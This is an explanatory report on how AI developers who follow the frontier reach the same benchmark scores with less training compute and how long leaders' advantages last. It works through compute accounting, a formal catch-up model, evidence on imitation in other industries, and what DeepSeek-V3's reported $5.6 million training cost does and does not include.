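# How Followers Reach Frontier AI Capability with Less Compute, and Whether That Keeps Leads Short

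## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time are called the frontier, and a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. Reaching the frontier is increasingly expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of how much AI capability a single country can build for itself, forecasts that individual training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Yet once one company has reached a given test score, others often match it soon afterwards and report spending far less. In this report, the *leader* is the developer that reaches a score first, and a *follower* is one that reaches it later. The time between them is both the follower's *lag* and the leader's *lead*.

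Many people generalize from this pattern. They argue that the computing power needed to reach a given score falls over time, so a follower needs less than the leader used, and leads stay short. The exception, they say, is if progress comes to depend on the sheer amount of computing power, because whoever has the most can then stay ahead.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that a country can hold a durable lead in AI, argues along these lines about the United States and China. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and drew $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, yet the best Chinese models closed in on the best American ones. The article attributes this to efficiency gains that let competitors reach frontier capability with far fewer resources. Its evidence on cost is too thin to fully support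 that explanation. Reaching the level of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, when GPT-3 was two years old. These figures show that an old capability became cheaper to reach, but they don't measure the cost of reaching a new one.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It too finds that the cost of modest capabilities has fallen steeply, but it attributes advances at the frontier mainly to growth in computing power, and concludes that nobody is likely to stay in front without rapidly expanding their supply of it. The two works disagree about whether the falling cost of a fixed score lets followers catch up with the frontier, and judging that requires knowing what the cost includes and what the score measures.

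### What the bill contains

A model of this kind is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights* or parameters. During training, a developer runs examples (mostly text) through the program and gradually adjusts the weights so that its predictions improve. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP, a quantity, is easily confused with FLOP per second, a speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens the first to a stock and the second to a flow.

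The work happens on GPUs, chips that engineers first designed for computer graphics and that can do a great many such operations at once. A *GPU-hour* is one of these chips working for one hour, and it is roughly what developers rent. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, turn hardware into training compute with one multiplication:

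$$C = N \times H \times L \times U$$

Here $N$ is the number of GPUs, $H$ the peak speed of each, $L$ the length of the run and $U$ the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. In language-model training, utilisation is usually 20% to 60%, because the chips spend time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

A tiny model illustrates the conversion. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, code for training a small chatbot from scratch. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, puts the rent for the machine Karpathy suggested, which has eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, at around $24 an hour, or $3 per GPU-hour. A three-hour run uses 24 GPU-hours and costs $72. An H100's peak speed is close to $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, so in 24 GPU-hours (86,400 GPU-seconds) the run can perform at most about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. At 40% utilisation it performs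 about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, using about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly a million times as much. At the same utilisation and rent, that would take about 26 million GPU-hours and cost about $80 million. Companies that own their chips or rent them on better terms pay different amounts, so the same FLOP count can correspond to quite different dollar costs.

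Outsiders can also estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Training takes about six operations per token (a word or a piece of one) for every parameter in use, so multiplying six by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens gives the total. For Llama, this estimate came within about 6% of a detailed count, and where both methods are possible, they differ by at most a factor of two. Few developers report their training compute, so for many models the figure people cite is an outsider's estimate.

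Training compute usually covers only the final run. A developer's *compute budget* also includes the computing power used for experiments, failed runs and serving users. Comparing a follower's costs with a leader's requires figures that cover the same thing. The $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its DeepSeek-V3 model, for instance, covers only training compute.

### What a matching score measures

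When people say that a follower has caught up, they usually mean that its model matches the leader's on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks graded in a standard way. A benchmark no longer separates the best models once they get nearly everything right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 experts, describes another problem, data contamination, in which benchmark questions appear in the training data and inflate scores. It also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a model will be in practice.

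A *capability index* gets round the wearing-out by merging many benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, averages a set of them (ten, at the end of 2025) in its Intelligence Index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fits a statistical model instead. Its Epoch Capabilities Index uses 41 benchmarks and a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability $C$; each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. The model's expected score is

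$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. The slope sets how sharply a benchmark separates models near that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of the 41, have the same difficulty, but a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI pins the scale down by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

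The twenty points between those two models may not represent the same improvement as the next twenty. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way a thermometer does: someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. A lag avoids this problem because it depends only on two dates, the day the leader reached a score and the day the follower reached the same one. The follower's score can still mislead, since a developer can tune a model to do well on well-known tests without making it equally good at anything else.

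### Why the bill falls

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. They attribute such declines to cheaper chips and better algorithms. For language models, help from existing models is a further cause.

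Newer GPUs do more operations per dollar, so the same training run costs less, but its FLOP count doesn't change.

Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given score. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describing this effect as shifting a curve. An innovation that lets a developer get 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million also lets a developer get 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. On this picture, rich and poor developers gain by the same factor. The effect is usually called *algorithmic progress*, which conventionally includes better training data as well as better methods. Epoch AI thinks the name is probably a misnomer, because data may account for most of the gains.

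Using existing models saves compute in a different way, because it builds on training that someone has already done. In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's language model BERT, with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That 3% doesn't include the compute for training BERT itself. A company at the frontier has no better outside model to learn from, so these savings go mostly to followers and to leaders making cheap versions of their own large models.

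An *open-weight* model helps followers more directly. Its developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model and train it further. Followers get the capability without paying for the original training, and the developer cannot take the weights back. (An open-source model comes with more, such as the training data and code, on terms that allow any use.)

Real price comparisons usually mix several causes. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000, and a nanochat run can now match it for $73, a roughly 600-fold drop. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this drop might be the product of four factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software more closely to the chips, and 8 from better data. These are rough guesses chosen to fit the total, and nobody has measured them separately. The largest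 factor is better data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat learns from carefully selected educational text, which probably helps it on the reasoning and knowledge tests used in the comparison. Some of the gain from better data may also come from existing models, because developers now use AI to write some of their training text.

The cause of the savings matters because a leader can keep some savings from followers more easily than others. Most developers can buy newer chips, though some governments restrict exports, and companies such as Google and Amazon design their own. Algorithms spread through published papers, leaks and employees who change jobs. Less now spreads through papers. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in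 2023. Learning from a leader's model requires access to its outputs, which the leader can try to limit.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

The term "algorithmic progress" also covers two quantities that *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the risks of advanced AI. *Catch-up progress* is the fall over time in the training compute needed to match a score that a model has already reached. Anyone with release dates, scores and compute estimates can measure it. Progress at the frontier is the capability that better algorithms add at a given amount of compute.

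Frontier progress is much harder to observe. Measuring it requires knowing how good a model developers could have built with, say, 2012 methods and a later year's compute, and nobody ran that experiment. Researchers estimate the answer by training a family of smaller models with the old methods, recording how performance rises with compute, and extrapolating the trend.

There are reasons to expect the two to move at different speeds. A follower can learn from the leader's outputs, and it knows from the leader's success that the score is attainable, and sometimes roughly how. On the other hand, MIRI's post allows that extra compute may help less and less at the frontier, which would make better algorithms especially valuable there. Either way, needing less compute to match last year's best model shortens a lead only if the leader has not moved on in the meantime. *Sovereign by necessity?*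 similarly grants that a fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheap, but adds that a country relying on it will by definition lag behind the systems its adversaries may field.

### Why the length of a lead matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If leads are always short, rivals will normally catch up before the leader can dominate them, although a short lead might still be enough if capability grew very fast during that lead.

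Companies care how long a lead lasts because the leader has to earn back what it spent on an expensive training run. Pilz and colleagues expect that the first developer to unlock a new capability will face less competition, or even have a full monopoly, until cheaper training lets others in. The shorter that period, the harder it is to recover the cost, unless the company uses that time to tie customers to its products.

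Everyone else needs time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues for making the most of "adaptation buffers" instead of trying to stop such capabilities from spreading. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner* describes these buffers as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. Governments could use that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, or to control laboratory equipment, before a model that helps people design pathogens is widely available. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that slower spread gives developers time to establish safety practices before more of them reach the frontier and coordination gets harder. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary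 Government Intervention?* argues that attempts to prevent the spread would probably fail because the core techniques are well known, but it also sees value in giving defenders more time.

So a short lead is good news for someone who fears domination by one company or country, and bad news for someone who fears misuse. The two concerns depend on slightly different periods, however. The lead, which matters for domination, ends when another developer, perhaps one nearly as rich, matches the leader. The adaptation buffer, which matters for misuse, normally lasts longer, until people with small budgets also have the capability. If the first follower to catch up releases its weights, both periods end at the same time.

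## A formal model of leads and catching up

How long a lead lasts depends on who benefits when training gets cheaper. Followers benefit, but the leader can also get a better model for the same money. Pilz and colleagues wrote down a simple formal model that separates these effects. They adapted it from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which examines whether firms with little data would catch up with data-rich ones if AI systems could learn from fewer examples. Tucker and colleagues concluded that they would catch up only partially, for reasons that also apply to compute.

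### One improvement, two effects

In the model, a developer invests $i$ dollars in training compute. Hardware turns the dollars into $b$ operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance $p$:

$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

$f_h$ stands for how much compute a dollar buys, and $f_a$ for how good a model you get from that compute. Pilz and colleagues use *performance* for something directly measurable, such as how accurately a model predicts text it hasn't seen. They use *capability* for what the model can do as a result, such as solving coding problems. Performance rises smoothly with compute, while a capability may appear suddenly.

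Both functions improve over time, so the curve of performance plotted against investment moves up and to the left. This shift lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, which lets more developers afford it (the *access effect*). The same shift also means that a given investment yields more performance, for the leader as well as everyone else (the *performance effect*).

The size of a lead also depends on how the curve shifts. Tucker and colleagues describe several possibilities, including one in which everyone gets a fixed extra amount of the input and one in which everyone's input grows by a constant factor. If one developer has 100 units and another has 10, giving each 5 more cuts the ratio between them from 10 to 7, while multiplying both by 5 leaves it at 10. Amodei describes a multiplicative shift, and the arithmetic below is based on one too.

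Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with three developers who each spend a constant amount: a large investor trying to push the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. At the start, nobody can afford X. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets it first, then the company, then the individual.

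They give no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose that X costs $300 million to reach at the start, that this cost falls fourfold every year, and that the three budgets are $100 million, $10 million and $10,000. The large investor reaches X after about ten months, the company after two and a half years, and the individual after nearly seven and a half. But by the time the company reaches X, the investor's $100 million buys what would have cost $3 billion at the start, ten times the original cost of X, so the company is still as far behind the investor as before.

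This is why Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to keep discovering new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, even while older capabilities spread. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) applied the same reasoning to DeepSeek, arguing that companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips can use its discoveries to train stronger models, unless they had already found the same methods and kept them private. An article in Just Security concluded that such advances make compute more important. This holds only if the leader's additional performance is worth something.

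### Where the performance effect runs out

Better performance isn't always useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a better model would hardly help anyone. An app that responds to a fixed set of voice commands gains nothing from recognizing rarer words. Pilz and colleagues call the point where further improvement adds little or no value a *performance ceiling*. Once the leader reaches one, smaller developers catch up as training keeps getting cheaper.

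Performance can seem to have reached a ceiling when it hasn't, though. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system that completes a task correctly 99% of the time. Raising that to 99.9% increases the expected number of tasks it finishes before its first error from 99 to 999, even though the gain looks trivial.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a theorem about a leader and a follower whose compute grows exponentially, with the follower's growing more slowly. If the measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap in performance eventually shrinks to zero. If it has no limit, then under mild conditions the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than $\log \log C$, where $C$ is training compute. As compute goes from $10^{25}$ to $10^{50}$ FLOP, $\log \log C$ (in base 10) rises only from 1.4 to 1.7.

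People can often measure the same ability on a scale that has a maximum or on one that doesn't. An engineer who checks a coding agent's work every few hours may care about how often the work is right. That cannot exceed 100%, so models trained with less compute eventually become as good for that engineer as models trained with more. Another engineer may care about how long a task the agent can finish at a tolerable error rate. That length has no obvious limit, and more compute keeps helping. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute, so a developer with much more compute can hold an advantage in reliability that barely shows in a percentage score. Even where the gap must eventually close, it generally widens first and may take a long time to close.

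The size of the gap matters less where only rank counts. In algorithmic trading, a slightly faster system can take most of the profit. Pilz and colleagues put litigation and competition for audiences in the same category and expect leaders with a marginal advantage to keep dominating there. Tucker and colleagues conclude that an improvement available to everyone makes no difference in a pure winner-takes-all market, since it doesn't change who ranks first.

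Leaders can also keep customers after losing their technical advantage. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, so customers may find it hard to switch even if a rival's model is as good. Size also helps, because a model that raises user engagement by 5% earns more for a company with more users, as Tucker and colleagues point out.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

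The three-developer story assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers get the same efficiency improvements, and that they can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop each assumption in turn.

Spending on leading models has grown. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, over twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier, and most developers cannot raise their budgets that much. Faster growth in the leader's spending widens its performance lead.

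Improvements also don't reach everyone equally. Large companies hire many of the best researchers and keep more of their methods secret than they used to. Companies that design their own chips probably also pay less for compute than their customers do. Secrecy therefore weakens the access effect for followers, while the leader gets the full performance effect. This weakening may not be permanent. Fogelson and colleagues note that on measures with an upper limit, a follower still catches up eventually as long as some progress continues to spread.

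The last assumption does not hold, which helps the follower. If a model's weights are open, anyone can use it without paying to train it. A thief who stole the weights could do the same. Paid access is a weaker form of sharing, because the owner can still charge, monitor and refuse service, but it gives users the capabilities of a model they could never afford to train.

### How long the lag should be

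The formula below for how long a follower takes to catch up is this reference's own calculation, based on Pilz and colleagues' model with the constant-factor assumption. They don't calculate that time themselves.

Suppose the leader reaches a score using $k$ times the training compute that the follower has. Let the compute needed for that score fall by a factor of $g$ every year. This factor, the yearly pace of catch-up progress, is the *catch-up rate*. After $t$ years the score needs $1/g^t$ of the leader's compute. The follower has $1/k$ of it, so it succeeds when $g^t = k$, which gives

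$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

With $k = 10$, the lag is 2.1 years if $g = 3$, 10 months if $g = 16$, and just under 7 months if $g = 60$. Published estimates of $g$ cover roughly that range.

Followers also buy more compute as time passes. If the follower's training compute grows by a factor of $h$ every year, it meets the falling requirement sooner:

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g + \ln h}$$

At $g = 3$ and $h = 4$, a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 11 months instead of 25. The table gives the lag in months for other cases.

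| Catch-up rate $g$ | $k=10$, follower's compute constant | $k=100$, follower's compute constant | $k=10$, follower's compute grows fourfold a year | $k=100$, follower's compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 50 | 11 | 22 |
| 16 | 10 | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| 60 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 10 |

Because the lag is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's compute and the follower's, a leader must greatly outspend the follower to extend its lead. Going from 10 times the follower's compute to 100 times only doubles the lag, and doubling it again would take 10,000 times the follower's compute.

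If the leader's compute also grows by a factor of $h$, $k$ stays the same from year to year, and so does the lag. The follower continues to match each of the leader's scores 11 months late, indefinitely. A steady lag in the data is therefore compatible with both developers' compute growing very fast, and it doesn't mean that the follower is about to overtake the leader.

The lag grows if the follower's compute is frozen, as a perfectly effective export ban might do. With $g = 3$, the follower that was 11 months behind needs 25 months from the day of the freeze to match the score the leader has on that day. The leader keeps quadrupling its compute each year, so $k$ rises to 40 after a year. The follower then needs 40 months to match the score the leader has at that point, and each further year adds another 15 months to the lag.

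On the day of the freeze, the follower is 11 or 25 months behind, depending on how the gap is measured. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, distinguishes *calendar lag*, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from *catch-up time*, how long the leader could stop work and remain ahead. The lag formula gives the catch-up time, assuming methods keep improving while the leader is idle. If followers get most of their methods from the leader, a halt would slow them too, and the catch-up time would be longer.

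A follower's lag can grow without its gap in scores growing. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) model a follower that never spends more than $1,000 on training. They assume that chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, and that the largest training runs use five times as much compute each year. Under these assumptions, the follower's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. By the lag formula, the follower retraces the leader's path at roughly half speed and falls almost six more months behind every year.

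Yet Gundlach and colleagues find that the difference in *loss*, the average error in predicting the next word or word-piece, peaks and then shrinks towards zero. Each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the loss that training can still remove, so a follower many tenfold increases behind eventually has nearly the same loss as the leader. Under their main assumptions, the difference peaks a little over three years after the two budgets were equal, or about ten years after with an older estimate of how loss falls with compute. They are less sure that this applies to models trained by trial and error or on AI-generated data, since such models can learn things that no fixed body of text contains.

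The lag formula depends most on the assumption that the follower has the same algorithms as the leader. If the follower lacks some of the leader's methods and needs $m$ times more compute as a result, $k$ becomes $km$. At $g = 3$, an $m$ of 3 adds exactly a year to the lag if the follower's compute is constant, and about five months if it quadruples annually. If the leader's private methods improve faster than the public ones, $m$ rises each year and the lead grows without any extra spending.

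By contrast, learning from the leader's model shortens the lag. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third, then $k = 10$ effectively becomes 3.3, and the 11-month lag falls to about 6. If it cuts the requirement by a factor of $k$ or more, compute is no longer an obstacle and the formula gives a lag of zero. The actual lag can't be zero, because collecting data, running the training and testing the result all take time, and the formula leaves out this minimum.

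The formula also treats $g$ as the same for large and small developers. If an improvement helps more at larger scale, a follower with a small run gets less from it, so the follower's lag is longer than the formula implies. $k$ compares single training runs, so it can differ a lot from the ratio of total compute budgets. If a leader has 20 times the follower's compute budget but uses 10% of it on its best run, while the follower uses 30%, $k$ is about 6.7.

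### What imitation costs in other industries

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, obtained data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that imitating a product cost on average about 65% of what the original had cost to develop and introduce, and took about 70% of the time.

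A follower that trains a model with a tenth of the leader's compute seems to do far better than Mansfield's imitators, but the two figures cover different things. Mansfield's imitation cost includes research, prototypes, factories and equipment, and starting up production and marketing. A training-compute figure leaves out nearly all of the equivalents. His time ratio counts from the start of the imitator's own research, so it doesn't measure the lag between the two products. It leaves out any wait before that research, and an imitator that began work before the original went on sale could follow it very closely.

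His results suggest that patents can do little to prevent imitation. Rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years. Patents raised the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of the 33 new products for which he had estimates. Drugs were the main exception.

Leads were getting shorter well before AI. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites a study of 46 major product innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered the market fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for 1967–86.

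Lieberman and Montgomery had set out the general theory much earlier, in *First Movers Advantages* (1988). The paper gives three reasons why a pioneer might keep its position: it leads in technology, it takes scarce assets before others can, or its customers face switching costs. The two later added network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. But followers can use research the pioneer paid for, wait until the uncertainty has gone, enter when the technology changes, or exploit the pioneer's slowness to adapt.

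Technological leadership is the pioneer's advantage that frontier developers most obviously have, and the one least likely to last. Lieberman (2010) says in *First Mover Advantage* that proprietary technology is hard to protect where progress is rapid, because rivals have more chances to leapfrog it. Distillation also resembles reverse engineering, one way know-how leaks in other industries, except that the product supplies the training material.

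Taking scarce assets early should matter more in AI than elsewhere, because advanced chips and the power to run them are scarce, and a leader directly raises $k$ by buying them up. Lieberman thinks that taking scarce assets early seldom gives a large advantage in practice. Even in AI, the lag grows only with the logarithm of $k$, so buying up chips and power lengthens it less than one might expect.

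Switching costs and network effects protect a company's sales more than its technical lead. This matters because most research on first movers measures market share. Lieberman and Montgomery cite money market funds, which are easy to copy. On average, the first fund of a type still held 29% of the market, the second 19% and the third 6%. An AI leader could likewise lose its benchmark lead within months and keep most of its customers.

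Among the follower's advantages, free-riding and the removal of uncertainty fit AI best, because a follower can learn from the leader's success and from its models' outputs. The leader's slowness to adapt fits less well, because frontier developers frequently replace their own models.

Pioneers in general have a poor record. One historical study of 36 product categories found that 47% of pioneers failed, compared with 8% of the firms that became early market leaders. Lieberman now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. He would still advise small startups to pioneer and large firms to follow quickly.

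AI leaders are unusual pioneers, however, because they try to be first with every generation of models. Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether a pioneer can stay ahead across generations. European mobile operators that pioneered 2G networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when 3G arrived. Samsung stayed ahead through several generations of memory chips. It earned high profits at the start of each generation, while it had little competition, and used them to pay for the next. An AI developer that could do the same would keep $k$ high, using the profits from each short lead to pay for the next.

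## DeepSeek-V3: what the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought thousands of GPUs for its trading algorithms. On 26 December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, with a detailed account of its training. On many standard tests V3 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a comparison DeepSeek published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), V3 scored 59% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, against 50% for GPT-4o and 65% for Claude. V3 was weaker at recalling obscure facts. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, and within weeks people were comparing that number with the billions that American companies spend on AI.

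### The sum behind the figure

According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2,664,000 GPU-hours. Extending the amount of text the model can handle at once took another 119,000. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, took only 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

$$(2{,}664{,}000 + 119{,}000 + 5{,}000) \times \$2 = \$5{,}576{,}000$$

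DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 54 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. It calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other GPUs more slowly. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so the $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed price. At the $3 per GPU-hour used in the nanochat example, the $5.6 million would become about $8.4 million.

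DeepSeek said the figure covers only the official training of V3, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model to see what it contributes.) The figure also excludes salaries. In post-training, V3 learned from the outputs of an early model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours don't include the compute used to build that model.

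Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding costs even within this narrow definition. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* checked this by assuming six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. To do that in 55 days, 2,048 H800s need to run at only about 23% of their peak speed, near the bottom of the usual range. If anything, DeepSeek used more GPU time than one would expect. The weights are public, so anyone can confirm the parameter count. We have only DeepSeek's report for the token count, although it is in line with other models of this size.

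### How DeepSeek reduced the compute

Meta also published the GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, the best open-weight model before V3. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, compares the two in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours, about 11 times V3's 2.8 million, yet V3 scored higher. Lambert lists five techniques, each with a different purpose, that could explain V3's efficiency, and leaves open which mattered most.

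Of V3's techniques, *mixture of experts* cuts training compute most directly. In a conventional language model, every token passes through all the parameters, so a bigger model takes proportionally more compute to train. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In nearly every layer of V3, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one more expert handles every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, so training takes about one-eighteenth as many operations as it would if all of them were active.

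A router may send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the GPUs holding the others idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly replaced the penalty with an adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underloaded ones. The adjustment affects which experts the router picks, but not how much their output counts.

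*Multi-head latent attention* saves memory. A language model processes each token using stored information about all the earlier ones, and in a long conversation this store (the *key-value cache*) becomes very large. V3 stores a compressed version and expands it when needed. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the reduction at about 93%. This mainly makes the model cheaper to run, so it directly explains little of the $5.6 million training cost. It may have helped indirectly, since models with latent attention did better in DeepSeek's earlier tests than models with other memory-saving designs, though Epoch AI isn't sure how far to trust those tests.

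DeepSeek also did most of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, where developers had typically used 16 bits. This halves the memory the numbers need and in theory doubles the chip's speed. But an 8-bit number can take at most 256 values. To fit numbers into that range, software normally divides a whole table of them by one factor, which depends on the largest, so a single extreme value squeezes all the rest towards zero. DeepSeek used a separate factor for each small group of numbers (128 at a time for intermediate results, blocks of 128 by 128 for weights), so an extreme value affects only its own group. It kept the most sensitive steps, such as attention and the router, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

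*Multi-token prediction* is meant to get more learning out of each token. Besides the next token, V3 learns to predict the one after it, using an extra module that shares parts of the main model. Developers can discard the module after training or use it to generate text faster. The extra prediction adds some computation, so it is worthwhile only if the model ends up better.

The remaining work went into moving data between GPUs, which is hard for a mixture of experts and harder on H800s. Each layer's 256 experts are spread over 64 GPUs in eight machines. In each of 58 layers, every token's data has to travel to eight experts and back. Epoch AI estimated that if all this traffic used the links between machines, just delivering the data to the experts would take over 11 days. Collecting the results and repeating the exchange in reverse to adjust the weights would multiply that time several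 times over, so communication alone could have taken longer than the whole run.

DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four machines. Each machine receives the token's data once over the slow external link, then passes it on over internal links that are about three times as fast. A scheduling method called DualPipe lets the GPUs keep calculating while data is in transit. Without this overlap, communication would have added about as much time as the calculation took. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle the traffic, giving up some calculating speed.

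Comparing the V3 and Llama runs helps show which of these techniques produced the elevenfold difference. The table's figures for operations per GPU-hour and for Llama's token count are calculated from its other numbers.

| | DeepSeek-V3 (pre-training) | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15.6 trillion |
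| Training compute | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| GPU-hours | 2.66 million | 30.8 million |
| FLOP per GPU-hour | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ |

DeepSeek got no more operations out of a GPU-hour than Meta did. Nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours arises because V3 has 37 billion active parameters, compared with Llama's 405 billion. The 8-bit arithmetic and the communication work also mattered a great deal, because without them a mixture of experts on chips with slow links would have lost much of its advantage while the chips waited for data.

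This accounting doesn't explain why V3 is better than Llama with at most a ninth of the compute. V3's extra inactive parameters, better data and multi-token prediction may all contribute, but nobody outside DeepSeek can separate their effects. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B also did clearly worse than V3 with about twice the compute, and attributes the gap to V3's better architecture and possibly better data.

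Most of the techniques were public before V3. Google researchers had described large mixture-of-experts models by 2021. DeepSeek published latent attention and its own version of mixture of experts with its previous model, DeepSeek-V2, in mid-2024, and Meta researchers published a form of multi-token prediction the same year. Several groups had written about 8-bit training, though DeepSeek describes V3 as the first demonstration on an extremely large model. Patel and colleagues dispute this, reporting that leading American companies had already been training this way for some time. They expected those companies to almost immediately copy any DeepSeek improvement they lacked, which would give leaders the performance effect too.

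### What critics add to the bill

Patel and colleagues compare the $5.6 million to one line in a product's bill of materials that people have mistaken for the cost of the whole product. They estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at a further $944 million.

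The $1.6 billion isn't the cost of V3 either, because the two companies also used those machines for trading, serving users and research on other models, and will have kept using them afterwards. Fifty thousand GPUs provide about 438 million GPU-hours a year, so V3's official training used about 0.6% of one year's capacity. The size of the fleet is uncertain. Lambert cites outside estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 GPUs, measured in equivalents of the A100, an older and slower chip.

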